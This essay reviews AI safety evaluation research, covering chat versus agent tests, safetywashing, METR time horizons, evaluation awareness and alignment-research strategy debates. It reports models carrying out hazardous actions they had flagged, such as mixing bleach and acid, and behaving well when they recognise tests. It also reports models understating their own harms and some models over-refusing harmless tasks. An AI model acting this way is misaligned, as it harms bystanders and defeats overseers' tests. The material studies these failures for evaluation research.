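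The total supports that conclusion only if the model's answers predict what it does as part of an agent. A model becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and turns its output into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the assumption that answers carry over to agents "scaffold-generalization" and think it is probably false.

Their main example concerns a model about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the tester tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that its weights will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans from a chat channel, a cheerful email about the new version, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out that the email mattered and that copying was possible. It could also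 combine whatever commands its tools allow, see the result of each step and change course, so a harmful plan might consist of steps that each look harmless.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which a scaffold made a model much better at puzzles or programming, which shows that scaffolds change what a model can do but not that they make it less safe. They also cite stronger evidence that models often carry out requests as agents that they refuse in chat. They concede that their case is preliminary and the question is still open.

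According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, testers still use questionnaires because they are easier to set up than realistic tests of agents, need much less computing power and produce answers that are easy to grade. Developers train models in a similar way, mostly by comparing two short answers to a single prompt, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect good behaviour learned in training to carry over badly too.

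### Comparing answers with actions

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a robotics study, is the most direct test so far of whether models' answers predict their actions. It gave six models the same eleven tasks in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Each instruction was harmless in itself, but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Every form included the information that revealed the danger.

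The models chose or carried out the dangerous action in 14 per cent of chat runs and 47 per cent of runs with the simulated arm. These figures include runs in which a model first declined but complied when the operator insisted. In the knife task, models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 runs when asked for a single answer, and in 69 of 120 runs when acting step by step.

Three models with open weights accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe as OpenAI's models in chat, at 2 per cent, but rose to 80 per cent with the arm. The three closed models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, showed no measurable change. Someone choosing a robot controller by its chat score could therefore have picked one of the most dangerous models in the test.

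In 73 per cent of the unsafe runs, the models flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its report, and then poured the bleach anyway. It would have passed a questionnaire that asked whether the mixture was dangerous.

Alt also tested which differences between chatting and acting mattered. Addressing the model as the robot, instead of asking it about one, had no measurable effect. Replacing the written description with a picture raised the rate of unsafe actions by 11 percentage points, asking for a plan in robot commands by 8, having the model act step by step by 7, and using the simulated arm by 9. With just eleven tasks, only the picture's effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results fit Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's view that several differences matter, but they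 cannot show which matters most.

This is one researcher's preprint about simulated accidents. A language model graded the single answers, while a program graded the arm runs from the state of the simulation. This difference in grading may account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 80 per cent.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations and compared the predictions with their actual behaviour. Asking about capable AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour just as well as asking about the model itself, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted it at least as well as the model's own description did. The one reliable effect of asking in the second person was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

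Personality questionnaires do no better, even when researchers write them for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents 300 items about habits such as flattering users and refusing too much. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behavior. On one trait, responsiveness, the answers correlated 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but 0.18 with ratings by people. A team that used the cheaper language-model judges to check its questionnaire could easily conclude that it worked.

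Some questions are so easy that the answers aren't informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked agents how committed they were to the rules, then pressured them to break those rules. Every agent in every run scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment, but between 2.9 and 6.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model, ended in a violation. The agents' earlier answers did not predict which runs these would be.

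Tests can also be too easy because the prompt tells the model about the problem, so they cannot detect a model that would never have looked for it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) let four models decide whether to look for signs of risk before acting. The models that checked most often were not necessarily the ones that stopped most often after finding a problem.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

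A convenient test may also measure a model's general capability instead of its safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put every test on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capability score.

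They then reversed the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
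| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting requests for harmful content | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

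The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the benchmarks at the top of the table correlated more strongly with general ability than ability tests usually do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks often measure capability by accident. A company can then train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

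Convenience explains part of the pattern. Three of the four benchmarks at the top ask questions with known right answers, which are easy to grade and which better models get right more often. But a better measure can be just as easy to use as a bad one. Ren and colleagues scored calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways from the same kind of data. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy in language models because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

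A high correlation with general ability suggests that companies will improve a property anyway as they build more capable models, so an extra safety researcher will probably achieve more elsewhere, even if the property is important. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be poor. MACHIAVELLI passes Ren's check, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young class it as a questionnaire, because the model picks from listed options in a story. The check can show that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, but not that the model would act as it does in the test.

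Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Their data show that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks will correlate with capability, which supports their recommendation to measure that correlation for every new safety benchmark. But the data don't show that theorists are wrong about which failures would be catastrophic.

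The models in their study are at least two years old, and developers have since put much more work into safeguards, so the figures may have changed, especially for jailbreaks. But the general criticism has continued. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in what could be learned from the results.

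### Where the long tasks run out

Tests of ability have a different limit, because models can outgrow them. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating the chance of success to task length, and finds where it crosses 50 per cent.

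Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warns on the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Five tasks provide very little information about a model's ability. If a model has an even chance of completing each of them and tries each once, it will complete four or five 19 per cent of the time and one or none another 19 per cent, so nearly two times in five it will look much better or much worse than it is.

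Near this limit, the results also depend more on how METR analyses them. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

METR's suite has too few long tasks, partly because models improved so quickly. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took human contractors 8 hours or less, and METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it must build much longer ones. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days. Such tasks are expensive because a person may need a working week just to show how long one takes.

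Task suites also go out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a long-run trend in which models' time horizon doubles every 196 days. At that rate, models would outgrow a suite with tasks ten times as long in about 21 months, and progress has been faster than that since 2023. METR has drifted into a streetlight problem without preferring easy questions, but it does report where its measurements stop being reliable, a warning that questionnaire scores lack.

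### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test misleading even when it covers the right behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

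Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of such remarks in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Alt found them in 19 per cent of runs with a single answer and 6 per cent of runs in which the model acted step by step. Most of the remarks came from DeepSeek. These counts miss any model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly only after researchers suppressed its internal signal for noticing tests, which suggests that counting remarks is not enough.

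A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model either never misbehaves or misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases, and a tester tries 100 cases without finding any misbehaviour. A safe model always passes, while an unsafe one passes with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the result favours the safe model by about 170 to 1. If the unsafe model recognises 90 per cent of the cases as tests and behaves well in them, its chance of passing rises to 61 per cent, and the same result favours the safe model by less than 2 to 1.

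Models' awareness of being tested is likely to hurt tests that are easy to build the most. A short prompt that lays out a moral choice looks like a test, and more capable models should be better at noticing this. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models that encountered the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so he had them do one or two ordinary tasks first. This realism takes extra work that convenient tests don't require. Awareness could also produce safetywashing in another way, since a more capable model may score higher because it is better at spotting tests.

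When OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

Awareness of being tested does not always make models look safer. DeepSeek's unsafe rate in Alt's study was 24 per cent when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not, but in one run it reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and mixed the chemicals. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the kind of test the model thinks it is taking, and that a model is more likely to comply when it thinks its abilities are being tested. The paper recommends reporting awareness separately for each kind of test, because a single rate can hide opposite effects.

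### When a cheap test is good enough

A reasonable defence of simple benchmarks is that a test is useful only if developers can afford to run it. They can run a cheap test on every new version of a model and catch a change for the worse within hours.

This defence works best for comparing versions of the same model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers trained models in a way that made them broadly harmful and then trained them back. The models' self-descriptions worsened and then improved, in step with separate measurements of how harmful they were. This is compatible with the 0.09 correlation in the personality study, because a self-report may be nearly useless for ranking 25 ordinary models and still reflect a large change in one of them.

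The harm also has to be common enough to appear in testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a benchmark of modest size can give strong evidence about harms above a certain rate, but that no passive benchmark of feasible size can do so for rarer ones. For the evidence to favour the model being safe over its being unsafe by 20 to 1, a tester needs 59 clean results if an unsafe model would fail 5 per cent of the time, and about 30,000 if it would fail once in 10,000 cases. Evaluation awareness raises both numbers, and if a model recognises every test, no number of clean results is enough.

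When a test is easy to run, a bad result deserves more trust than a good one. Qwen3.8-27B was the least safe model in every form of Alt's test, and its rate of 42 per cent in chat was a fair warning of its 90 per cent with the robot arm. DeepSeek's 2 per cent in chat gave no warning. Chat was a fair guide to the three closed models, but Alt could learn this only by running the robot test on them too. *Lumen-bench* (2026) found equally large differences between models. Among cases where the model made a substantive tool call, Llama-4-Scout both took a harmful action and refused or objected in about half, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4.1. A developer who relies on a test that is easy to run therefore also needs to run the harder one from time to time, and again whenever a model or its training changes substantially.

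Tests that are easy to run should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model can score well by refusing everything. OpenAI's two models were the safest in Alt's study, but they left between 19 and 28 per cent of the harmless tasks unfinished, partly because they stopped to ask about disposing of harmless liquids.

Realistic tests are also becoming easier to build. Alt wrote his benchmark alone, with help from an AI coding assistant, and published the tasks for others to use. Expense is now a weaker excuse for testing a robot controller or an office agent by questionnaire, though it still holds for failures nobody can safely stage, such as a full loss of control.

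Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would reserve questionnaires for narrow risks that arise only in chat. For broader risks, they want testers to try the questionnaire on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the questionnaire doesn't detect the misbehavior, a good score from any other model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

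## Are the accusations really disagreements about where the risk lies?

Experiments can test Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's complaint about questionnaires, but most other critics object to the choice of problem and disagree about what researchers should study instead. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI made a complaint much like Wentworth's in a forum post arguing that various plans miss the hard part of alignment. The table compares both with the other critics.

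| Critic | What the field neglects | Why, according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Aligning systems far more capable than people | People with quick results stay, and others flinch from hard problems |
| Soares | Keeping a system aligned when its abilities suddenly spread | Most plans assume that the problem will not arise |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Deskilling and addiction | Regulation, commercial interest and quick results |
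| Silva and Oduro | Harm to Black communities | The field inherited a narrow idea of whose safety counts |
| Some commenters on Wentworth's post | Contact with real AI systems | Theorists can work on toy models without testing them |

The terms of search theory help show what these people disagree about. *p* is now the chance that a line of work contains a solution, and *q* is the chance that one more project finds the solution if it is there.

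### The sharp left turn

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities start to spread rapidly into new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of what people can now do also came from culture instead of genes, and he similarly expects an AI system to pick up abilities in ways its training process does not control.

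Soares asks whether other researchers' plans would solve this problem if they worked as intended. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful. He replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system pursuing even a simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another is to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He thinks the second system would stop understanding the first once that system began to invent its own concepts, and that if it did keep up, someone would have to align it too. Eric Drexler would divide the work among narrow AI services, none of them dangerous alone, but Soares thinks this avoids the problem.

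Soares gives Wentworth credit for aiming at the real difficulty. Wentworth suspected that concepts have a common format, which people might use to find and select the concepts inside an AI system. Soares doubted that this would work, and in a dialogue Soares invented, Wentworth admits that he is mostly working on something else.

Soares warned that all his dialogues were imaginary and might be unfair to the real people. He praised researchers who work on other problems and strongly supported more interpretability research, though he thought the people doing it were aiming too low to reshape an AI system's mind.

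One can agree with Soares that truthfulness training would not survive a sharp left turn and still doubt that there will be one. He gives this objection to a fictional character who finds him overconfident and whose views resemble those of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. The character argues that no one was steering natural selection to make people care about its goal, so a little cleverness in training might be enough. Soares answers that he has considered many clever ideas and can see how they would fail.

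This is a dispute about *p*. If alignment methods that work on today's models would also work on far more capable ones, experiments on today's models are a likely place to find a solution. If Soares is right, *p* for that place is close to zero, and most of the field is searching in the wrong place. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, is more hopeful and argues that some older worries do not apply to language models. Measured in years of work, it ranks AI safety as harder than developing steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It still guesses that researchers are only 10 to 20 per cent of the way there and doubts that they will finish in time. A high *p* for current methods would therefore not show that the current amount of work is enough.

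### Whose catastrophe?

The critics concerned with present harms mostly disagree about which harms matter most. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of people by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism has already been catastrophic.

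Evidence could in principle change what Tegmark, Hinton and their critics believe about the chance of extinction, but it could not settle how they should weigh a small or uncertain chance of extinction against harm happening now, which is partly a moral question. Two people could agree on every *p* and *q* in alignment research and still direct researchers to different problems.

Judgements of importance can also make some problems easier to study. Silva and Oduro point out that the safety frameworks published by AI developers set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while most, with NVIDIA and Cohere as the named exceptions, have none for discrimination. In their view, these frameworks determine which tests get built, and the tests influence what research can get funded and published. If so, some harms are easier for researchers to study partly because companies had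 already decided that those harms mattered.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, and argue that even a modest loss of skill per person would add up. They also searched the documentation for seven families of models released between 2022 and 2025. Companies had considered discrimination and hate speech from the start and gave increasing attention to weapons and cyberattacks, but said little about deskilling or addiction. The argument that deskilling matters depends partly on whether people who rely on chatbots lose skills, which researchers can measure.

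Silva and Oduro trace the neglect of racism to the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement, which they connect with eugenics. Ease of study has little to do with their explanation. If they are right, the field has a serious fault, but it isn't a streetlight effect, because researchers are following their values and would neglect racism even if it were easy to study. Unlike Wentworth, they also stated in advance which findings would count against them, such as a rise in research on race at the technical conferences alongside the rise in safety research.

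### Mathematics as a lamp

Theorists usually make the accusation of streetlighting, but some people make it against them. A commenter on Wentworth's post said that some days he was half-tempted to call all theoretical alignment work streetlighting. He argued that its mathematics gives unearned rigour to claims based on toy models, which leave out how real systems are built and trained. Physicists can make progress on hard theories because experiments show which ones are wrong. Where they lack experiments, as in string theory, they are still arguing about whether to continue. He added that the accusation was unfair and that he did not fully endorse it.

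Another commenter called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, similarly describes Paul Christiano's later research as an attempt to solve alignment by "galaxy-brained math proofs". The post predicts that alignment will advance as deep learning did, through experiment and often by crude tricks.

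Defenders of theory replied that machine-learning researchers also reason about systems with unlimited computing power, as a standard way to see what a model predicts at the limit. They also challenged the experimenters to say what a superintelligent system would do without relying on the usual analogies. This is a fair answer to the complaint that theorists are unusually unrealistic, but it doesn't show whether their theories are right.

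Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, says that until recently nearly all theorists of reinforcement learning (training by reward) studied problems small enough to write out as a table of every situation, because theorems about those are easier to prove. He also suspected that learning theorists spent decades on models with few parameters relative to their data because these were easier to study, though they tell us little about modern neural networks.

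Rif Saurous, a graduate student in that field around 2000, sent Ngo a more complicated account. He and his colleagues sincerely believed that their theory explained how brains learn. But they also preferred certain methods for their better theory and ease of training, and they let each reason reinforce the other. They could not reproduce Yann LeCun's neural network results, and they dismissed the idea that neural networks were the way forward. About ten years later, other researchers, helped by faster hardware, proved them wrong.

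Experimenters mainly claim that *q* is low for theory, because theorists without experiments cannot tell when they have gone wrong. Theorists mainly claim that *p* is low for experiments on today's models. Both could be right, in which case neither is a good place to look.

### How far can a difference in *p* go?

If the disagreement is only about *p*, the probability that the risk lies in a given area, then one person may say "streetlighting" where another sees work on the likeliest source of risk, and the word adds nothing to the disagreement. But a difference in *p* can justify only a limited concentration of effort in one area.

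Suppose one look in the dark has a 5 per cent chance of finding the key if it is there, and nobody has looked there yet. The table gives the lowest prior probability that the key is under the lamp for which another look there would still be the better choice.

| Next look under the lamp | If each look there finds a key that is there 50% of the time | If each look there finds a key that is there 10% of the time |
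|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9% | 33% |
| 3rd | 29% | 38% |
| 5th | 62% | 43% |
| 10th | 98% | 56% |

A critic might start with a *p* of 20 per cent for the lamp and a defender with 60 per cent. If each look has a 50 per cent chance of finding a key that is there, they disagree about whether to take a third look, but by the fifth the defender should also want to move. Only someone who was nearly certain at the start could justify a tenth. If each look is much less thorough, the defender can reasonably stay for the tenth, while the critic would never have searched under the lamp.

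People can therefore disagree about *p* and still agree that a field has worked on one area for too long, provided they agree on how quickly returns there diminish. This kind of accusation doesn't require a rival theory of where the greatest danger lies, and it has often come from people who worked in the crowded area. Examples are Rando's complaint about later jailbreak papers and the DeepMind team's verdict on its own sparse autoencoders.

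### The argument under Wentworth's post

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth took his accusation of streetlighting as given. He said that a kinder post would answer every researcher's defence of their own work, but that it would run to hundreds of pages and nobody would write it. He linked to other posts, asked objectors to argue there, and apologised to the researchers he was criticising. One reader quoted his excuse that the post wasn't going to get done any other way and replied, "Speaking about streetlighting...", apparently suggesting that Wentworth was doing the same thing himself.

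The commenter who approved of about 90 per cent of the alignment work they knew suggested a rough test of Wentworth's view: whether he could talk those researchers out of their plans. The test is weak, since clever people often fail to persuade each other even when one of them is right. But it does suggest that the two sides had different estimates, and that at least one group had thought about the big problem and reached a different answer.

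One critic reported that researchers rarely insist their work will solve alignment, but say it is valuable anyway, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. Another critic admitted that this is a reasonable defence of streetlighting in a young science, and he somewhat agreed with it. He thought the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outward from the easy ones, but objected that this would take far too long because alignment has "a cruel deadline".

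Someone else in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same deadline, arguing that if dangerous systems are five years away or less, mainstream AI developers won't have time to adopt a new approach, so researchers should work within the current one. Likewise, the man in the earlier example, when he had little time, did better to search under the lamp he had than to build a new one. Anyone who concludes from a short deadline that people should leave the lamp must also believe that there is almost nothing under it, so the argument again depends on *p*.

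At least in the comments, Wentworth mostly exempted interpretability, the largest topic in published safety research, from his accusation. He told a commenter who defended it that he did not usually count it as prosaic alignment, and that with about ten times as much time it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. He thought 90 per cent of it was bad, but that the field did not reward the worst work. He judged other work by whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem.

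One later reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but objected to the assumption that researchers must confront the hard problem head-on. Another pointed out that the lists of core problems Wentworth relied on all differ, and that Christiano had once published 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. This critic concluded that most people must be wrong about what the hard part is, and that anyone who sticks to a wrong view may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed method. The critic guessed that such stubbornness had done as much damage in alignment as streetlighting. The argument supports spreading people across several hard problems, but it does little to defend crowding onto the easy ones.

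One of the organisers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception, also disagreed with him. He considered mathematical work neglected and possibly crucial, but thought that in many possible futures theory fails or comes too late and prosaic methods work. Someone replied that prosaic research was valuable too, but that it was now much less neglected, so an additional researcher would achieve more on theory. This claim about marginal value is more modest than Wentworth's charge and easier to defend, because it can be true even if the people already doing prosaic work chose well.

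### Ngo's retrospective

Ngo's 2026 series of posts, *What just happened?*, adds a complaint that *p* and *q* do not capture. He argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable over the past decade, so the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If that is right, a project that is likely to succeed could still make the world more dangerous.

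He now considers agent foundations the only branch of alignment that consistently seeks deep scientific understanding, and the only one he would promote without reservation. He acknowledges that he works in this branch, but he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety, which makes him a rare example of someone whose estimate of *p* changed a great deal.

Ngo blames much of the shift away from theory on prestige. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. One of its staff explained that agent foundations had "not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo objects that the funder was relying on the judgement of people who did not yet take the danger seriously. Ease may have partly shaped what those researchers respected, but a funder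 who follows reputation can misjudge a problem without considering how hard it is.

Wei Dai answered that MIRI's judgement was no better. He said its plan around 2013 was to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, so more money would have paid for that. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had never clearly retracted the plan, and cited what a former employee had told him. Ngo also argued that the plan would have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

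Another reader disagreed about *p*, saying that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton. He conceded that some fields stay messy, and that it is hard to tell from inside whether a subject is messy or only poorly understood.

Some of the argument was about labels. A reader listed research that seemed real to her, including work that applies new mathematics to how neural networks learn. Ngo liked it too, but said that it didn't belong to prosaic alignment and that some of it counted as agent foundations. Wentworth had done the same with interpretability. When critics put the promising work in their own category, the rest of the field looks worse, and a reader who sorted the work differently could reject the accusation while agreeing with the critics about the merits of every project.

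### People who doubt their own problem

All of this assumes that researchers work where they think the solution lies. Some say that they don't.

One early member of the agent foundations field, commenting on Ngo's posts, says a paper there credits him with its main result. He sees little connection between the field and the AI systems now being developed, calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. He isn't deceiving himself or anyone else, and his work contributes to a streetlight effect only if funders support it, or newcomers choose it, because they believe it will reduce the danger from AI.

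Other admissions are more about pressure. In a comment on Wentworth's post, a junior researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should. He was much happier after he stopped, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. A physics student who expected AI to kill everyone wanted to help, but feared that the obvious training programme would lead to streetlight research. A defender of that programme agreed that new researchers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted to give some of them a year or two without a deadline every six months.

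The charge against these researchers does not depend on whose estimate of *p* is right, because by their own estimates they are, or were, working in the wrong place. The debate under Wentworth's post did not establish how many other researchers this is true of. One critic asked whether funders knew that more than 90 per cent of their money went to people who did not seriously claim to be working on the main problem, and marked the figure "citation needed". The commenter who had defended the field replied that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew did claim to be working on it.

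## What is the case for working on tractable problems first?

Many researchers defend their choice of easier problems. One argument comes from search theory, where an unlikely place can be worth searching if searching it takes little effort. Four other arguments concern what makes a problem worth working on, what progress looks like before anyone recognises it, where researchers discover mistakes, and whether AI systems could do the hard part.

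### Problems without an attack

In *You and Your Research* (2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that a problem becomes important only when "you have a reasonable attack", however large the consequences of solving it. He noted that nobody at Bell Laboratories, where he had spent thirty years, had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not count these as important problems because nobody had an idea of how to attack them. The biologist Peter Medawar thought along similar lines, and called his 1967 essay collection *The Art of the Soluble*.

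By this standard, Wentworth's Alice did nothing wrong when she dropped her problem after months without finding a way to approach it. Hamming also defended small problems. He thought fame had ruined the later work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, because famous scientists want a big result immediately and stop planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow".

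But Hamming also criticized safe work. He said the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he doesn't expect to be important or to lead to anything important. He once asked a table of chemists what the important problems in their field were, which of them they were working on, and why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't going to lead to something important. He thought the best scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. A researcher who follows Hamming may spend the year on an easier problem, but she has to keep the hard one in mind and be able to explain how the easier one might lead to something important.

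Alignment differs from antigravity because physicists can ignore antigravity forever and miss only the rewards of solving it, whereas if a company builds a superintelligence, people will have to live with the result whether or not anyone had a reasonable attack on alignment. A problem can also lack an attack because nobody has spent long enough looking for one. Hamming says Einstein was about 12 or 14 when he wondered what a light wave would look like to someone travelling alongside it. Einstein answered the question more than ten years later, when he published special relativity at 26. Hamming adds that scientists who can't solve a problem sometimes get an important result by studying why they can't. These are reasons for a few people to keep working on a problem that has no attack, though it would be a poor plan for most of a field.

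### Progress that looks like a toy

Leo Gao, an AI researcher commenting on Wentworth's post, was sympathetic to the view that most prosaic alignment is streetlighting, but thought it a mistake to conclude that the whole field was misguided. He pointed to the history of language models. Some older researchers in language and vision held that neural networks were missing the essence of language because they learned syntax without meaning, or matched patterns without any model of the world. These researchers concluded that making the networks bigger was not progress towards intelligence.

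Gao thought the sceptics' view had been reasonable, because neural networks are still rather shallow in some ways and making them bigger does eventually run into trouble. But the sceptics were wrong to infer that there had been no progress just because no network yet had all of human intelligence. He added that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, and that the field has advanced alarmingly fast anyway. So the existence of bad work, or of incentives that produce it, does not prove that a field has no good work.

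Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work is also the work that spreads. He accepted, up to a point, that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. But he thought one could often see that a project was not progress, because it failed his test of staying relevant to a full solution.

Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI too. For a long time people looked down on simply making models larger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, almost nobody noticed the paper that measured how models improve with scale, and even the GPT-3 paper got little attention at first. When GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusement that people would soon forget. Gao thought interpretability was in a similar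 position.

This answers Wentworth's point about what spreads, but it does little to support the most popular alignment research. If most people overlook the important papers, a topic's popularity is no evidence of its importance, and funders who follow fashion will miss the next GPT-2. The analogy also relies on an approach that succeeded. Researchers have rightly dismissed many others, and the sceptics would look wise in those cases. One reader doubted that the sceptics had lost, and cited a recent paper by someone who still denied that language models understand or produce language.

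Wentworth exempted interpretability from his criticism, so he and Gao mainly disagreed about four other kinds of work that Gao thought plausibly good: model organisms, the study of when networks generalise well, reward systems that hold up when a model tries hard to exploit them, and scalable oversight. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, except for one school of research on generalisation. Another participant complained that critics repeat their general objection without connecting it to the details of anyone's research. In that participant's experience, researchers who hear a detailed objection are often willing to change direction.

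### Where mistakes show

Theorists can go wrong for a long time without noticing. One reader of Wentworth's post quoted the AI safety advocate Conor Leahy as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they have regular contact with reality.

Suppose a researcher reasons through 20 steps and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. She reaches a sound conclusion 36 per cent of the time. If she can check for mistakes with an experiment after every fifth step, and redo those five steps until they are right, she always reaches a sound conclusion, after about 26 steps of work on average. This is a strong reason to prefer problems where errors can be detected, even if those problems are less interesting.

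Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge the results. For some research, they check whether a number goes up or down. In what he calls normal science, they use experiments or mathematical proofs to settle who is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record there fairly weak. He counts most current experiments on AI models as normal science done in unusually good conditions, because researchers can look inside a model and run tests at computer speed. He counts attempts to define agency as conceptual. Theorists can check their work with proofs, but a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions, and someone still has to judge whether the definitions describe a real AI system.

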